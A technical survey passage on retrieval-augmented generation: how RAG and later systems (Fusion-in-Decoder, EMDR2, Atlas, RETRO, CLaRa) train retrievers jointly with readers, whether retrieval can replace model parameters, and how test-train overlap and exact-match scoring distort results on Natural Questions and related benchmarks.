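To measure the effect of training the retriever, Lewis and colleagues compared the full model with a version that trained BART but kept the question encoder frozen. They also tried replacing DPR's retriever with BM25. The table gives exact match on the development sets for the question datasets and accuracy for FEVER, all in percent.

| Version | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec | FEVER, three labels |
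|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Sequence, BM25 | 31.8 | 44.1 | 36.6 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
| RAG-Sequence, frozen | 41.2 | 52.1 | 41.8 | 52.6 | 72.9 |
| RAG-Sequence, trained | 44.0 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 53.4 | 74.5 |
| RAG-Token, BM25 | 29.7 | 41.5 | 32.1 | 33.1 | 75.1 |
| RAG-Token, frozen | 37.8 | 50.1 | 37.1 | 51.1 | 72.9 |
| RAG-Token, trained | 43.5 | 54.8 | 46.5 | 51.9 | 74.5 |

On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 12.2 points higher than its BM25 version. DPR's separate training on labelled passages accounted for 9.4 of these points and joint training for 2.8, a little under a quarter. Joint training accounted for a larger share of the gain over DPR's complete system, which scored 39.8% on the same development questions. Replacing DPR's reader with BART and summing over passages added 1.4 points, and joint training added another 2.8, two thirds of the total gain. RAG-Token depended on joint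 training even more, since its frozen version scored lower than DPR. On CuratedTrec, the gain of 0.8 points amounts to a single question.

These gains are compatible with the similar test in which joint training did not improve DPR, because the two systems use the retriever's scores differently. DPR's reader selects a passage itself, so the retriever's exact scores hardly matter once the passages have been retrieved. RAG has no such selection step and uses the retriever's scores to weight the answers, so training can improve it by adjusting the weights of passages it would have retrieved anyway.

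That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because joint training has also improved the search itself. Cao and colleagues repeated RAG's training with a newer retriever and a 7-billion-parameter generator. The share of questions with the most relevant passage in the top ten rose from 63.7% to 67.0% on Natural Questions and from 66.7% to 69.5% on TriviaQA. A language model chose which passages counted as most relevant, so these figures are less certain than ones based on human labels.

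BM25 had the best results on FEVER, with 75.1% accuracy for three labels and 91.6% for two, compared with 74.5% and 90.6% for the trained retriever. Lewis and colleagues suggest that FEVER suits BM25's word matching because its claims centre on named people and things. The trained retriever made little difference for Jeopardy clues, where RAG-Token scored 22.6 with it and 22.3 with BM25.

BM25's poor results on factual questions may exaggerate its weakness. Lewis and colleagues turned its scores into passage weights as they did DPR's, by taking exponentials. A passage that scores five points higher than another then gets about 148 times the weight, so the sum may often have depended on a single passage.

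### Freezing the passage encoder

A reviewer of the RAG paper found the reason for freezing the passage encoder unclear and asked for an experiment to support it. In the *NeurIPS Rebuttal*, Lewis and colleagues called the experiment out of scope, but agreed that training the encoder might improve results while requiring much more computation.

Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Models*, ran such experiments on smaller collections. Their version, RAG-end2end, also trains the passage encoder and rebuilds the index in the background, as REALM does. The table compares exact-match scores for the original RAG and RAG-end2end after training on questions from each field.

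| Collection | Passages | Passage encoder frozen | Passage encoder trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 research papers | 250,000 | 2.95 | 8.08 |
| News articles | 85,000 | 7.26 | 8.39 |
| Conversations | 110,000 | 12.09 | 24.25 |

Training the passage encoder doubled accuracy on conversations, which look very different from the Wikipedia passages DPR had learned from. Adapting the retriever separately was less effective. Siriwardhana and colleagues first trained DPR on artificial questions about the conversations, and then trained RAG with the passage encoder frozen. This version scored 15.78%, and RAG-end2end scored 25.95%. Both were also trained to reconstruct a sentence from retrieved passages.

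The passage encoder can matter even when the text comes from Wikipedia. On a collection of 30,000 Wikipedia passages built from SQuAD, the score rose from 28.12% with the original RAG to 40.02% with RAG-end2end. But the paper labels the baseline "RAG-original", which elsewhere means a model that has not trained on the new questions. If it means the same here, some of the gain comes from training on the questions.

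The benefit of rebuilding the index is less clear for the whole of Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues needed six hours to rebuild an index of 24 million passages, and doing so every 2,000 to 5,000 steps improved accuracy only marginally. Rebuilding every 100 steps helped a great deal on a collection of 68,000 passages, but on Wikipedia it would have added 1,200 hours to a single experiment. Freezing the encoder was therefore a reasonable way to save computation in RAG's original use, though nobody has shown that frequent rebuilding wouldn't help there.

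### Retrieval collapse

Joint training can also make the retriever useless. In early experiments on tasks such as story writing, Lewis and colleagues found that RAG's retriever began to return the same passages for every input, which they call retrieval collapse. BART then learned to ignore the passages, and RAG did no better than BART alone.

"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" suggests two possible causes for the retriever's failure on stories. Stories may depend less on facts, and their greater length may make the training signal less informative. The retriever learns nothing when all passages help equally, as with the easily guessed words that REALM avoided masking. Once BART ignores the passages, this happens for every input, so further training cannot repair the retriever.

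Long outputs could also cause trouble in RAG-Sequence, because small effects on each token multiply. If one passage made each token of a 200-token story 2% more probable than another passage did, it would make the whole story about 52 times more probable. Training would strongly favour that passage, even if it had only helped BART write in a suitable style. A passage that does this for most stories could come to dominate the search.

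Lewis and colleagues also tried adding REALM's empty passage to RAG, with three ways of setting its score, but none improved performance, so they left it out. On MS MARCO, they noticed that RAG had learned to use a substitute: it always retrieved one particular set of passages for questions that were unlikely to benefit from a search. This is harmless when it affects only those questions, but in a collapse RAG retrieves the same passages for every question.

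*Hindsight* (Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) studied a milder failure in conversations based on Wikipedia. If someone mentions liking jazz, for example, passages on New Orleans and on Miles Davis could both lead to a good reply, but the training data contain only one reply. RAG's loss then places conflicting requirements on BART. BART should give the recorded reply a high probability only with the passage that reply was based on, so that the retriever learns to find that passage, but it should also do well with any relevant passage, so that it can use whatever the retriever finds.

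A retriever trained with RAG's loss ranked the passage behind the recorded reply in its top ten 52.8% of the time, and in its top 100 only 55.8% of the time. It tended to choose many similar, "safe" passages. Paranjape and colleagues therefore added a second retriever that is given the recorded reply during training and guides the first. The top-ten figure rose to 63.9%, and BART's replies shared more distinctive words with the passages it received. On MS MARCO, where most questions have one right answer, the second retriever raised the top-ten figure by only 1.2 points.

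For short factual answers, RAG's simple sum has held up well. In tests by Cao and colleagues, it scored 50.5% on Natural Questions, compared with 49.0% for a method similar to *Hindsight* and 51.1% for their own more elaborate method.

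## Joint training after 2020

RAG's generator reads one passage at a time, and RAG then adds up the results. Within months of RAG's release, a reader that used all the passages together scored higher. But this reader does not use the retriever's scores after the search, so RAG's method of training the retriever does not work with it. Later research on joint training has largely looked for other ways to pass a training signal from the reader to the retriever.

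### Reading 100 passages at once

*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder. It uses T5, whose encoder turns the input text into vectors and whose decoder writes the output one token at a time. For each token, the decoder attends to the encoder's vectors by taking a weighted average of them, with more weight on those that matter most for that token. Fusion-in-Decoder encodes each retrieved passage separately, along with the question and the title of the article it came from. It then joins the vectors from all the passages into one sequence, so the decoder can combine facts from several passages.

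Encoding the passages separately saves computation because the encoder compares each word piece with every other word piece in the same input. For 100 passages of 250 word pieces each, separate encoding reduces the number of pairs from 625 million to 6.25 million.

With passages from DPR, Izacard and Grave's Fusion-in-Decoder scored 48.2% exact match on Natural Questions with 220 million parameters and 51.4% with 770 million, compared with 44.5% for RAG. Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 100 added 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA, whereas most readers that copy answer spans from the passages did best with 10 to 20. Izacard and Grave trained only the reader, using DPR or BM25 as the retriever without further training, and left end-to-end training for future work.

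The obstacle to joint training is that Fusion-in-Decoder's formula for the answer does not include the retriever's probabilities. RAG multiplies the answer probability for each passage by that passage's retrieval probability p(z | x) and sums the results, so a small change in a passage's score changes the total. Fusion-in-Decoder instead computes p(y | x, z₁…z₁₀₀), where the scores only determine which 100 passages are included. A small change in one score usually leaves that list unchanged, so the gradient for the retriever is zero.

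In principle, one could restore the sum by treating the whole set of passages as the latent variable:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, S) · p(S | x), summed over all possible sets of passages S

But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 passages from 100 candidates, far too many to run the reader separately on each set.

### Learning from the reader's attention

In *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2020), Izacard and Grave trained the retriever to imitate the reader. They assumed that a passage is useful if the decoder attends to it strongly. To score each passage, they took the decoder's attention scores as it produced the answer's first token and averaged them over all the passage's tokens and all the decoder's layers and attention heads.

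They checked this assumption by cutting DPR's 100 passages to 10. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 42.9% when they kept DPR's top ten, but only to 46.8% when they kept the ten with the highest reader attention scores. The reader's attention was therefore a much better guide to useful passages than DPR's ranking.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Train the reader on the current passages for each question.
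2. Compute the attention score of every passage.
3. Train the retriever to give the passages similar relative scores.
4. Fetch new passages with the updated retriever.

The loss in the third step is

L = Σ g(z) · log [g(z) / p(z | x)], summed over the retrieved passages z

where g(z) is the passage's attention score converted into a probability. The loss is zero when the retriever's probabilities equal the reader's. The retriever gets its gradient from this loss and the reader gets its own from predicting the answer, so no gradient passes from one to the other.

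The method needs only questions and answers, and it does not reward a passage merely for containing the answer string. The reader can learn to give less attention to passages that contain the string by chance, but this is not guaranteed.

The result depends heavily on the passages used in the first round. The table gives percentages on the Natural Questions test set with the smaller reader.

| Source of the first passages | Recall at 20 | Exact match |
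|---|---|---|
| BERT, not trained for search | 68.8 | 40.0 |
| BM25 | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| DPR | 84.3 | 50.1 |

When it started from BM25, and so used no labelled passages, the system slightly outperformed Fusion-in-Decoder with DPR. When it started from untrained BERT, its recall at 20 on the development questions rose from 4.8% to 67.8% in three rounds, but the system was still far behind. *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) adapts the method to decoder-only language models by using the attention from output tokens to earlier text.

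### EMDR2 and the value of labelled passages

Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, trained both components in a single process. Their method, EMDR2, maximizes the sum of two terms:

log p(y | x, z₁…z_K) + log Σ SG[p(y | x, z_k)] · p(z_k | x), with the sum over the top K passages

The first term trains the Fusion-in-Decoder reader on all K passages together. The second term, the same sum used in REALM and RAG, trains the retriever. The reader runs again on each passage separately to compute this sum.

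SG stands for stop-gradient, which makes training treat the value in brackets as a fixed number. Without it, the second term would also train the reader to answer from one passage at a time, which it never does in use. The stop-gradient also saves computation and memory, because training does not have to work backwards through the single-passage runs.

The first term scores the passages together, but the second scores each one alone, which is a drawback when a question needs more than one passage. Suppose one passage names the director of a film and another gives that director's birthplace. The reader can use both to say where the director was born, but neither helps much alone, so the second term does little to train the retriever to find either.

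Sachan and colleagues trained EMDR2 without labelled passages. They pretrained the retriever on the inverse cloze task, then trained the retriever and reader on masked names, and then on questions and answers. They updated the passage encoder throughout and rebuilt the index every 500 steps. The table compares test-set exact match for EMDR2 and for separately trained systems of the same size, all reading 50 passages.

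| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, masked names only | 40.1 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| Separate, DPR retriever | 48.3 | 66.3 | 45.2 |
| Separate, masked names and labelled passages | 50.4 | 68.8 | 46.8 |
| EMDR2 | 52.5 | 71.4 | 48.7 |

The first and last rows have the same pretraining, so training the retriever together with the reader on questions and answers added 12.4 points on Natural Questions. EMDR2 also beat attention distillation, though by slightly less than the EMDR2 paper suggests. That paper lists 49.6% for attention distillation, whose own paper reported 50.1%.

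These results qualify DPR's finding that joint training added nothing once a retriever had learned from labels. Sachan and colleagues also started EMDR2 from DPR's retriever and an ordinary T5 reader. On the development questions, this pair scored 47.3% with separate training and 50.0% with joint training, and recall at 50 rose from 82.3% to 86.3%. The retriever that had never seen labelled passages started at 66.4% recall and also reached 86.3%, so learning from labels first did not improve recall after joint training.

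The two experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference made joint training worthwhile. Karpukhin and colleagues froze the passage encoder, and their reader chose one passage to copy from. EMDR2 trained the passage encoder and combined evidence from 50 passages. It also needed 16 large graphics processors, so DPR remained the easier method for anyone who had labels.

### Atlas: comparing the training signals

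*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of using signals from the reader to train the retriever. The system combines a Fusion-in-Decoder reader with Contriever, a dense retriever pretrained on unlabelled text. The aim was to learn a task from only a few dozen examples.

Two of the four signals were attention distillation and the retriever's part of EMDR2. The third, perplexity distillation, trains the retriever to match how probable the right answer is when the reader sees each passage alone. The fourth, leave-one-out, measures how much the prediction worsens when one passage is removed from the reader's input. The table shows results for a reader with 3 billion parameters after joint pretraining with each signal. The averages cover Natural Questions, conversation and fact checking.

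| Signal during pretraining | Natural Questions, 64 examples | Average, 64 examples | Average, 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (retriever fixed) | 39.9 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Attention distillation | 40.9 | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| EMDR2 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| Perplexity distillation | 45.0 | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 41.8 | 43.7 | 50.8 |

All four signals helped with 64 examples, but with 1,024 the differences were small, with some signals helping and others hurting. Without any joint pretraining, the average was 30.0 with 64 examples and 34.9 with 1,024. Most of the gain therefore came from training the reader on retrieved passages, even when the retriever did not change. Training the retriever mattered more during fine-tuning, where freezing it cut the Natural Questions score from 45.0% to 36.8% with 64 examples and from 47.0% to 38.0% with 1,024.

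Izacard and colleagues chose perplexity distillation because it was more stable than EMDR2 or attention distillation and took less computation than leave-one-out. It also corrects a weakness of the REALM formula, which barely raises the score of a useful passage that the retriever ranks low. For example, three passages might have retriever probabilities of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01, and the reader might give the right answer probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80 from them. EMDR2 pushes the third passage's score up by 0.08. Perplexity distillation sets its target without using the retriever's current probabilities. The third passage's target is 0.80 / (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.80), or 0.84, so the push is 0.84 − 0.01 = 0.83, about ten times as strong.

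The choice may not suit every dataset, however. Sachan and colleagues had tried essentially the same loss in place of their own. On Natural Questions, the model trained with it scored 49.9%, close to EMDR2's 50.4%, but on WebQuestions training diverged and the score fell from 49.9% to 28.8%.

Atlas also shows when rebuilding the index is practical. Its Wikipedia index held 37 million passages. With 64 examples per step and 20 passages per example, the reader processes 1.28 million passages in 1,000 steps. The reader is about 25 times the size of the retriever, and a training step takes about four times as much computation as running the model, so those 1,000 steps take as much computation as encoding 128 million passages with the retriever. Rebuilding the index every 1,000 steps therefore adds about 30% to the computation. This percentage falls as the reader gets larger.

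Two alternatives require less computation. Retrieving ten times as many passages as the reader needs, and re-encoding only those, adds about 10% to the computation. Training only the question encoder adds none. With 64 examples, this second method did slightly better on average than updating everything, perhaps because there was less to overfit, but with 1,024 examples it scored about two points lower on Natural Questions.

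The largest Atlas model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4% on Natural Questions after training on 64 examples. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6%. Atlas was fine-tuned on the examples, while PaLM only had them in its prompt, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference. Training on the full dataset raised Atlas's score to 60.4%, and using a copy of Wikipedia from about when Google users had asked the questions raised it further to 64.0%.

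### RETRO: a frozen retriever for trillions of tokens

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, kept the retriever fixed instead of training it. Their model, RETRO, divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar chunks, called neighbours, in a database by comparing vectors from an unmodified BERT. The language model then attends to these neighbours, and to the text that originally followed them, as it generates the next chunk. Training updates only the language model and the small network that encodes the neighbours.

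RETRO kept BERT frozen mainly because of scale. Its database held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during evaluation, too many to re-encode repeatedly. Searching the database during training would also have been too slow, but because the vectors never changed, Borgeaud and colleagues could find the neighbours of every training chunk in advance and store them with the data.

RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of varied text, with 25 times fewer parameters. Some of this performance came from copying passages that closely matched the test text, although the developers had removed near-duplicate documents. RETRO's strength in predicting text carried over only partly to question answering. Izacard and colleagues list it at 45.5% on Natural Questions, compared with 51.4% for the larger version of Fusion-in-Decoder.

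### How the name came to cover separate training

Large language models made joint training optional, because they could use passages placed in their prompts without special training. In an early case from 2022, described by Izacard and colleagues, researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, 15 example questions and 50 passages from Google Search. The better of two versions scored 38.4% on Natural Questions but required running the model 450 times per question. Atlas scored 38.7% with the same number of examples and passages, using a small fraction of the computation.

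Separate training also lets a developer replace either component without retraining the other, and use a language model whose weights are not public. This had become the usual arrangement by 2025. He, Bai and colleagues (2025) write in *CLaRa* that most retrieval-augmented generation systems optimize retrieval and generation separately. They present this as a fault that their method corrects, but their description matches how others now use the term "retrieval-augmented generation".

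Igbekele and Daramola (2026), in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, define retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as connecting a language model to an external knowledge base while it generates text. They say this lets the model use current knowledge without necessarily being retrained. From a review of 40 papers, they list four common ways to combine retrieval with generation, one of which is "End-to-End RAG". The 2020 RAG model trained its question encoder and generator together, a step that its developers emphasized but that most systems now called RAG omit.

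### Learning retrieval from the model's success again

Several recent methods return to training retrieval from a language model's predictions. They differ in which parts they update.

| Method | Receives a gradient | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| REPLUG | Retriever | Language model |
| Revela | Retriever and language model | Nothing, though both update only small added sets of weights |
| CLaRa | Question encoder and generator | Document vectors |
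| Models that write search queries | Language model | Search engine |

REPLUG adapts the idea behind perplexity distillation to models that read passages from the prompt. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the language model stays frozen, and the retriever learns to favour passages that make the right text more probable. They object that a frozen model's probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and so unreliable for training the retriever.

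Revela trains both the retriever and the language model. The retriever's similarity scores weight the language model's attention to the other texts in the batch, so they affect the prediction again, after Fusion-in-Decoder had removed them from it. When one text helps predict another, training raises the similarity between them. On BEIR, a collection of general search tasks, Revela matched a retriever called E5 using about a thousandth of the training data and a tenth of the computation. BEIR tests only search, so this result does not show how much a question answering system would gain.

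CLaRa compresses each document into a few vectors that serve for both searching and reading. The compressor then stays frozen while the question encoder and generator learn from predicting the answer. Choosing the top documents is an all-or-nothing step, so He and colleagues use a technique called straight-through estimation:

Z = Z_hard + Z_soft − SG[Z_soft]

Here Z_hard is 1 for a chosen document and 0 for the rest, and Z_soft contains smooth probabilities computed from the scores. When the system runs, the two soft terms cancel, leaving the hard choice. When it computes gradients, it treats the hard choice and the stopped soft term as constants, so the question encoder learns from an approximate gradient, as if the choice had been smooth.

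One question in the CLaRa paper asks how many yards the nephew of Ivory Lee Brown, an American football player, gained in his first college season. When He and colleagues converted the trained question vector back into words, the results included "NFL" and "Oklahoma". Neither word is in the question, but both appear in the passage about the nephew, Adrian Peterson, who played for Oklahoma. The question encoder had apparently learned to add likely clues to the search. On four question answering datasets, CLaRa outperformed fine-tuned systems that read full text, even with documents compressed to a sixteenth of their length. But it learns by choosing among a set of candidate documents for each question, which is easier than searching millions of passages.

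Other developers leave the search engine as it is and train the language model to use it. Izacard and colleagues cite several projects from 2021 and 2022 in which large models learned to write text queries and read the results. No gradient can pass through an ordinary search engine, so the model has to learn from examples of good queries or from rewards for queries that lead to correct answers. But the model can rewrite a question before searching and search again after reading the first results, whereas RAG searches only once. Developers can also use rewards to train a retriever, but He and colleagues criticize one such method as unstable and inefficient because it has to sample several sets of documents for each question.

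### Can retrieval replace parameters?

A common argument for retrieval is that it lets a small model match a much larger one, and early evidence on factual questions supports this. A Fusion-in-Decoder model with 770 million parameters and BM25 retrieval scored 44.1% on Natural Questions, while the closed-book T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 36.6%. Izacard and Grave note that the two systems use about the same amount of memory when the stored text is included, so retrieval reduces the number of parameters rather than the total storage.

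Atlas gives mixed evidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test drawn from exams in 57 subjects. With five examples per subject, the 770-million-parameter Atlas scored 38.9%, while a closed-book T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 36.1%. But the largest Atlas reached only 47.9%, well below the 67.5% scored by Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval that used about 14 times as much training computation. Many exam questions require calculation or reasoning, so a relevant passage alone is not enough to answer them.

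Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied the trade-off under more controlled conditions. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model five passages per question from collections of up to 20 billion tokens, and tested it on nine benchmarks. They fitted the results with the formula

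L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the searched collection. L is a loss that falls as the right answer becomes more probable, P is the loss without retrieval, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted for each benchmark. If δ is positive, retrieval helps smaller models more. If ζ is positive, it helps models with less training per parameter more.

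Both constants were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. For Natural Questions, δ is 0.604. With ten training tokens per parameter and a collection of one token per parameter, the formula predicts about 11 times as large a reduction in loss for the 30-million-parameter model as for the 3-billion-parameter one. Larger collections added little, since one token per parameter already achieved a median of 91% of the largest observed gain.

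For the three largest models, 72% to 92% of the gain remained when the collection contained only text from the model's own training data, so most of it did not depend on new information. The models had evidently not retained, or could not recall, much of the information in that data.

Singh and colleagues also estimated how many extra training tokens would give the same improvement as one token in the retrieval collection. The figure passed one at about five training tokens per parameter. On Natural Questions it was 0.2 at one training token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred. A heavily trained model learns little from more text, so the high figures can reflect only a small gain from retrieval.

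The pattern reversed for accuracy. On all six multiple-choice benchmarks with usable results, retrieval reduced errors more for larger and better-trained models. If a passage raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 5% and that of a wrong answer from 2% to 10%, the loss improves a lot, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. Small models may often improve in this way, so the larger improvement in their loss is weak evidence that retrieval can substitute for model size.

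The study also measures how much training text retrieval can replace, not how large a model it can replace. Its 8-billion-parameter retriever was larger than any of the models it served. Encoding the collection took about 12 times as much computation as pretraining the smallest model, and a quarter as much as pretraining the largest. Exact match barely changed across the models on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. Singh and colleagues therefore could not fit an accuracy formula for these two benchmarks, the closest to the task that ORQA, REALM and RAG were built for.

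None of the models in the 2026 results learned to use retrieved passages during training. RETRO did, and its gain from retrieval stayed constant from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, although it also had a far larger database and a different measure of success. Most of Atlas's few-shot accuracy came from the same kind of training. The 2026 results therefore probably underestimate what a small model could do if its developers trained it to use retrieved passages.

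## How much of the benchmark scores was memorised from training questions

Researchers compared ORQA, REALM, RAG and their rivals mainly by exact match on test questions that the systems had not trained on. The questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions were split at random into training and test sets. No test question exactly duplicates a training question, but reworded versions of the same question can appear in both sets. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) measured how often this happens and how systems score on test questions with and without a reworded version in the training set. Patrick Lewis, its first author, had also led the RAG paper.

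### Repeated answers and repeated questions

To count repeated answers, the three researchers normalized the reference answers as for exact match. A test question counted as overlapping if any of its reference answers was also a reference answer to some training question. Such overlap doesn't always mean the questions are similar, since "David Bowie" or "8" could answer many different questions. But it does let a system answer correctly by choosing from a list of answers in its training data.

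Repeated questions are harder to count, because software misses some paraphrases and wrongly matches some questions that differ in meaning. So the researchers drew 1,000 test questions at random from each dataset for people to check. For each one, they collected the training questions whose answers matched its answer fully or partly. If there were more than 50, they kept the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. Three annotators then looked for a training question that meant the same thing and had the same answer. Two people annotated the same 100 examples and agreed on 93% of them.

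| Dataset | Reference answers per question | Answer also in training set | Question also in training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.2 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 13.7 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 2.4 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

TriviaQA has the highest answer overlap, partly because it accepts many forms of each answer. The question overlap figures are lower bounds because the annotators never saw paraphrases whose listed answers were worded entirely differently.

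Most of the repeats are obvious. The Natural Questions test set contains "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie", both with the answer Jason Marsden. Of 100 repeated pairs that the researchers examined, 81 differed by only one or two words, and five took more sophisticated understanding to recognise. One of those five test questions asks which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived on. The matching training question asks for the English island where Aidan founded a monastery, and adds that a 1970s folk-rock band has the same name.

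### Scores on repeated and new questions

The researchers then scored several systems separately on each kind of question. They also built two versions of a baseline that finds the training question most similar to the test question and copies its answer, without using Wikipedia. One version compares questions by their DPR vectors and the other by TF-IDF. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions, in percent.

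| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B (no search) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (no search) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest question, DPR vectors | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearest question, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

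The overall scores overstate how well all these systems answer new questions. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the sample, and RAG got 70.7% of them right, so they account for about 23 of RAG's 44.5 points. They account for about 22 of BART's 26.5 points.

Copying the nearest training question's answer scored 26.7% on Natural Questions. This was slightly more than BART and the 26.5% scored by the system with BM25 and a BERT reader that Lee and colleagues had compared with ORQA. A score at that level therefore does not prove that a system can find or understand evidence.

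Memorization explains only part of the drop on new questions. Common answers, such as countries, small numbers and famous people, are likely to appear in the training set too, so the questions with no overlap tend to have rarer answers. These questions would probably be harder even for a system that had memorized nothing.

The audit also shows that retrieval helped systems generalize. On test questions where neither the question nor the answer was repeated from training, RAG scored 24.8%, T5-11B scored 9.4%, and BART, RAG's generator, scored 0.8% without retrieval. T5-11B outscored every retrieval system on repeated questions. RAG led T5-11B by 7.9 points on the whole test set and by 15.4 on the questions with no overlap, so the overall scores understated its advantage on new questions by about half.

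WebQuestions is an exception. T5-11B scored 22.0% on its questions with no overlap, about the same as RAG's 21.1% and DPR's 22.2%. Most of the dataset's questions are about well-known people and places, so T5-11B had probably learned many of the answers during pretraining.

The evidence that RAG generalized better than DPR is mixed. RAG's lead on Natural Questions came mostly from questions with no overlap with the training data, where it was 5.5 points ahead. On such questions in TriviaQA, DPR led by 2.4 points, although DPR's overall TriviaQA score matches that of the version that also used BM25.

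Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel did not test ORQA or REALM. Both systems were fine-tuned on the same training questions, so repeats probably raised their scores too, but by an unknown amount.

### New names and new combinations

In a second study, *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) examined what makes a new question difficult. They broke each question into its question word, its verb, any names with Wikipedia articles, and the remaining phrases. They then sorted the test questions into three groups: repeated questions; new combinations, whose parts all occur in the training questions but never together in one of them; and questions with a name that no training question mentions. Four annotators checked the groups. The table gives exact match scores on Natural Questions, in percent.

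| System | Repeated question | New combination | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The retrieval systems did better with new names than with new combinations of familiar parts, while the closed-book models did worse with new names. T5-11B often reused answers from the training data, which made up 53.3% of its answers to questions with new names.

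New combinations seem to have been harder for the retrieval systems because the reader model had to choose among many passages on the right subject. Search was not the cause, since DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer for about 75% of the questions in both groups. For example, when asked how many farmers there are in the USA, Fusion-in-Decoder answered "2.2 million", which was the number of farms in a passage on American agriculture. The right answer, 3.2 million, was in another passage from the same article.

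To test whether unfamiliar names caused errors, Liu and colleagues replaced the unfamiliar name in 100 questions, and in the accompanying passages, with a familiar one. Fusion-in-Decoder gave the same answer in 73% of cases, so the names were not the main obstacle. This does not contradict DPR's poor results on rare names in the questions built from Wikidata, because a name can be missing from the training questions and still be well known, and because the swap tested only the reader, not the retriever.

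When the same study gave Fusion-in-Decoder random passages, the model got almost no questions right. Its high score on repeated questions therefore also depended on retrieved text. Training on a question may have taught the model what to look for in the passages, rather than stored the answer in its weights. But the test cannot rule out stored answers, because a model that has learned to rely on its passages may follow them even when they are useless.

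### Correct answers that exact match rejects

Repeated questions make the systems look better at answering new ones than they are, but exact match understates their accuracy by rejecting some correct answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues measured this understatement in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), using 301 questions from the Natural Questions test set. Twelve systems produced 1,490 different answers. Two of the researchers judged each answer with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer. A third person decided the 202 answers on which they disagreed. The table gives the percentage correct for six of the systems.

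| System | Exact match | Human judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | +12.9 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 47.8 | 64.8 | +17.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder with attention distillation | 50.8 | 73.1 | +22.3 |
| EMDR2 | 53.2 | 73.1 | +19.9 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9 | 75.8 | +41.9 |
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 | +58.8 |

DPR, which copies its answers from passages, gained the least. Exact match probably underrated ORQA and REALM by a similar amount, and RAG by somewhat more. The judges' scores strengthen the evidence for joint training, because EMDR2 led the separately trained Fusion-in-Decoder by 8.3 points in their scoring and by 5.4 on exact match.

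The largest corrections were for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered without searching. It tended to write long statements, which rarely match a short reference answer. Given 64 examples, it finished ahead of every retrieval system, with a lead of 2.7 points, or about eight questions. The advantage retrieval had in the 2020 audit therefore does not hold against all larger closed-book models, at least on these questions.

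Of the 493 correct answers that exact match rejected, about half meant the same as a reference answer but were worded differently. Another 20.6% were for questions with several right answers, where the dataset listed only some of them, and 15.0% differed from the reference in how specific they were, such as "July 4, 1960" instead of "1960". About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. For example, the dataset gives "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the correct answer is "Mestizos".

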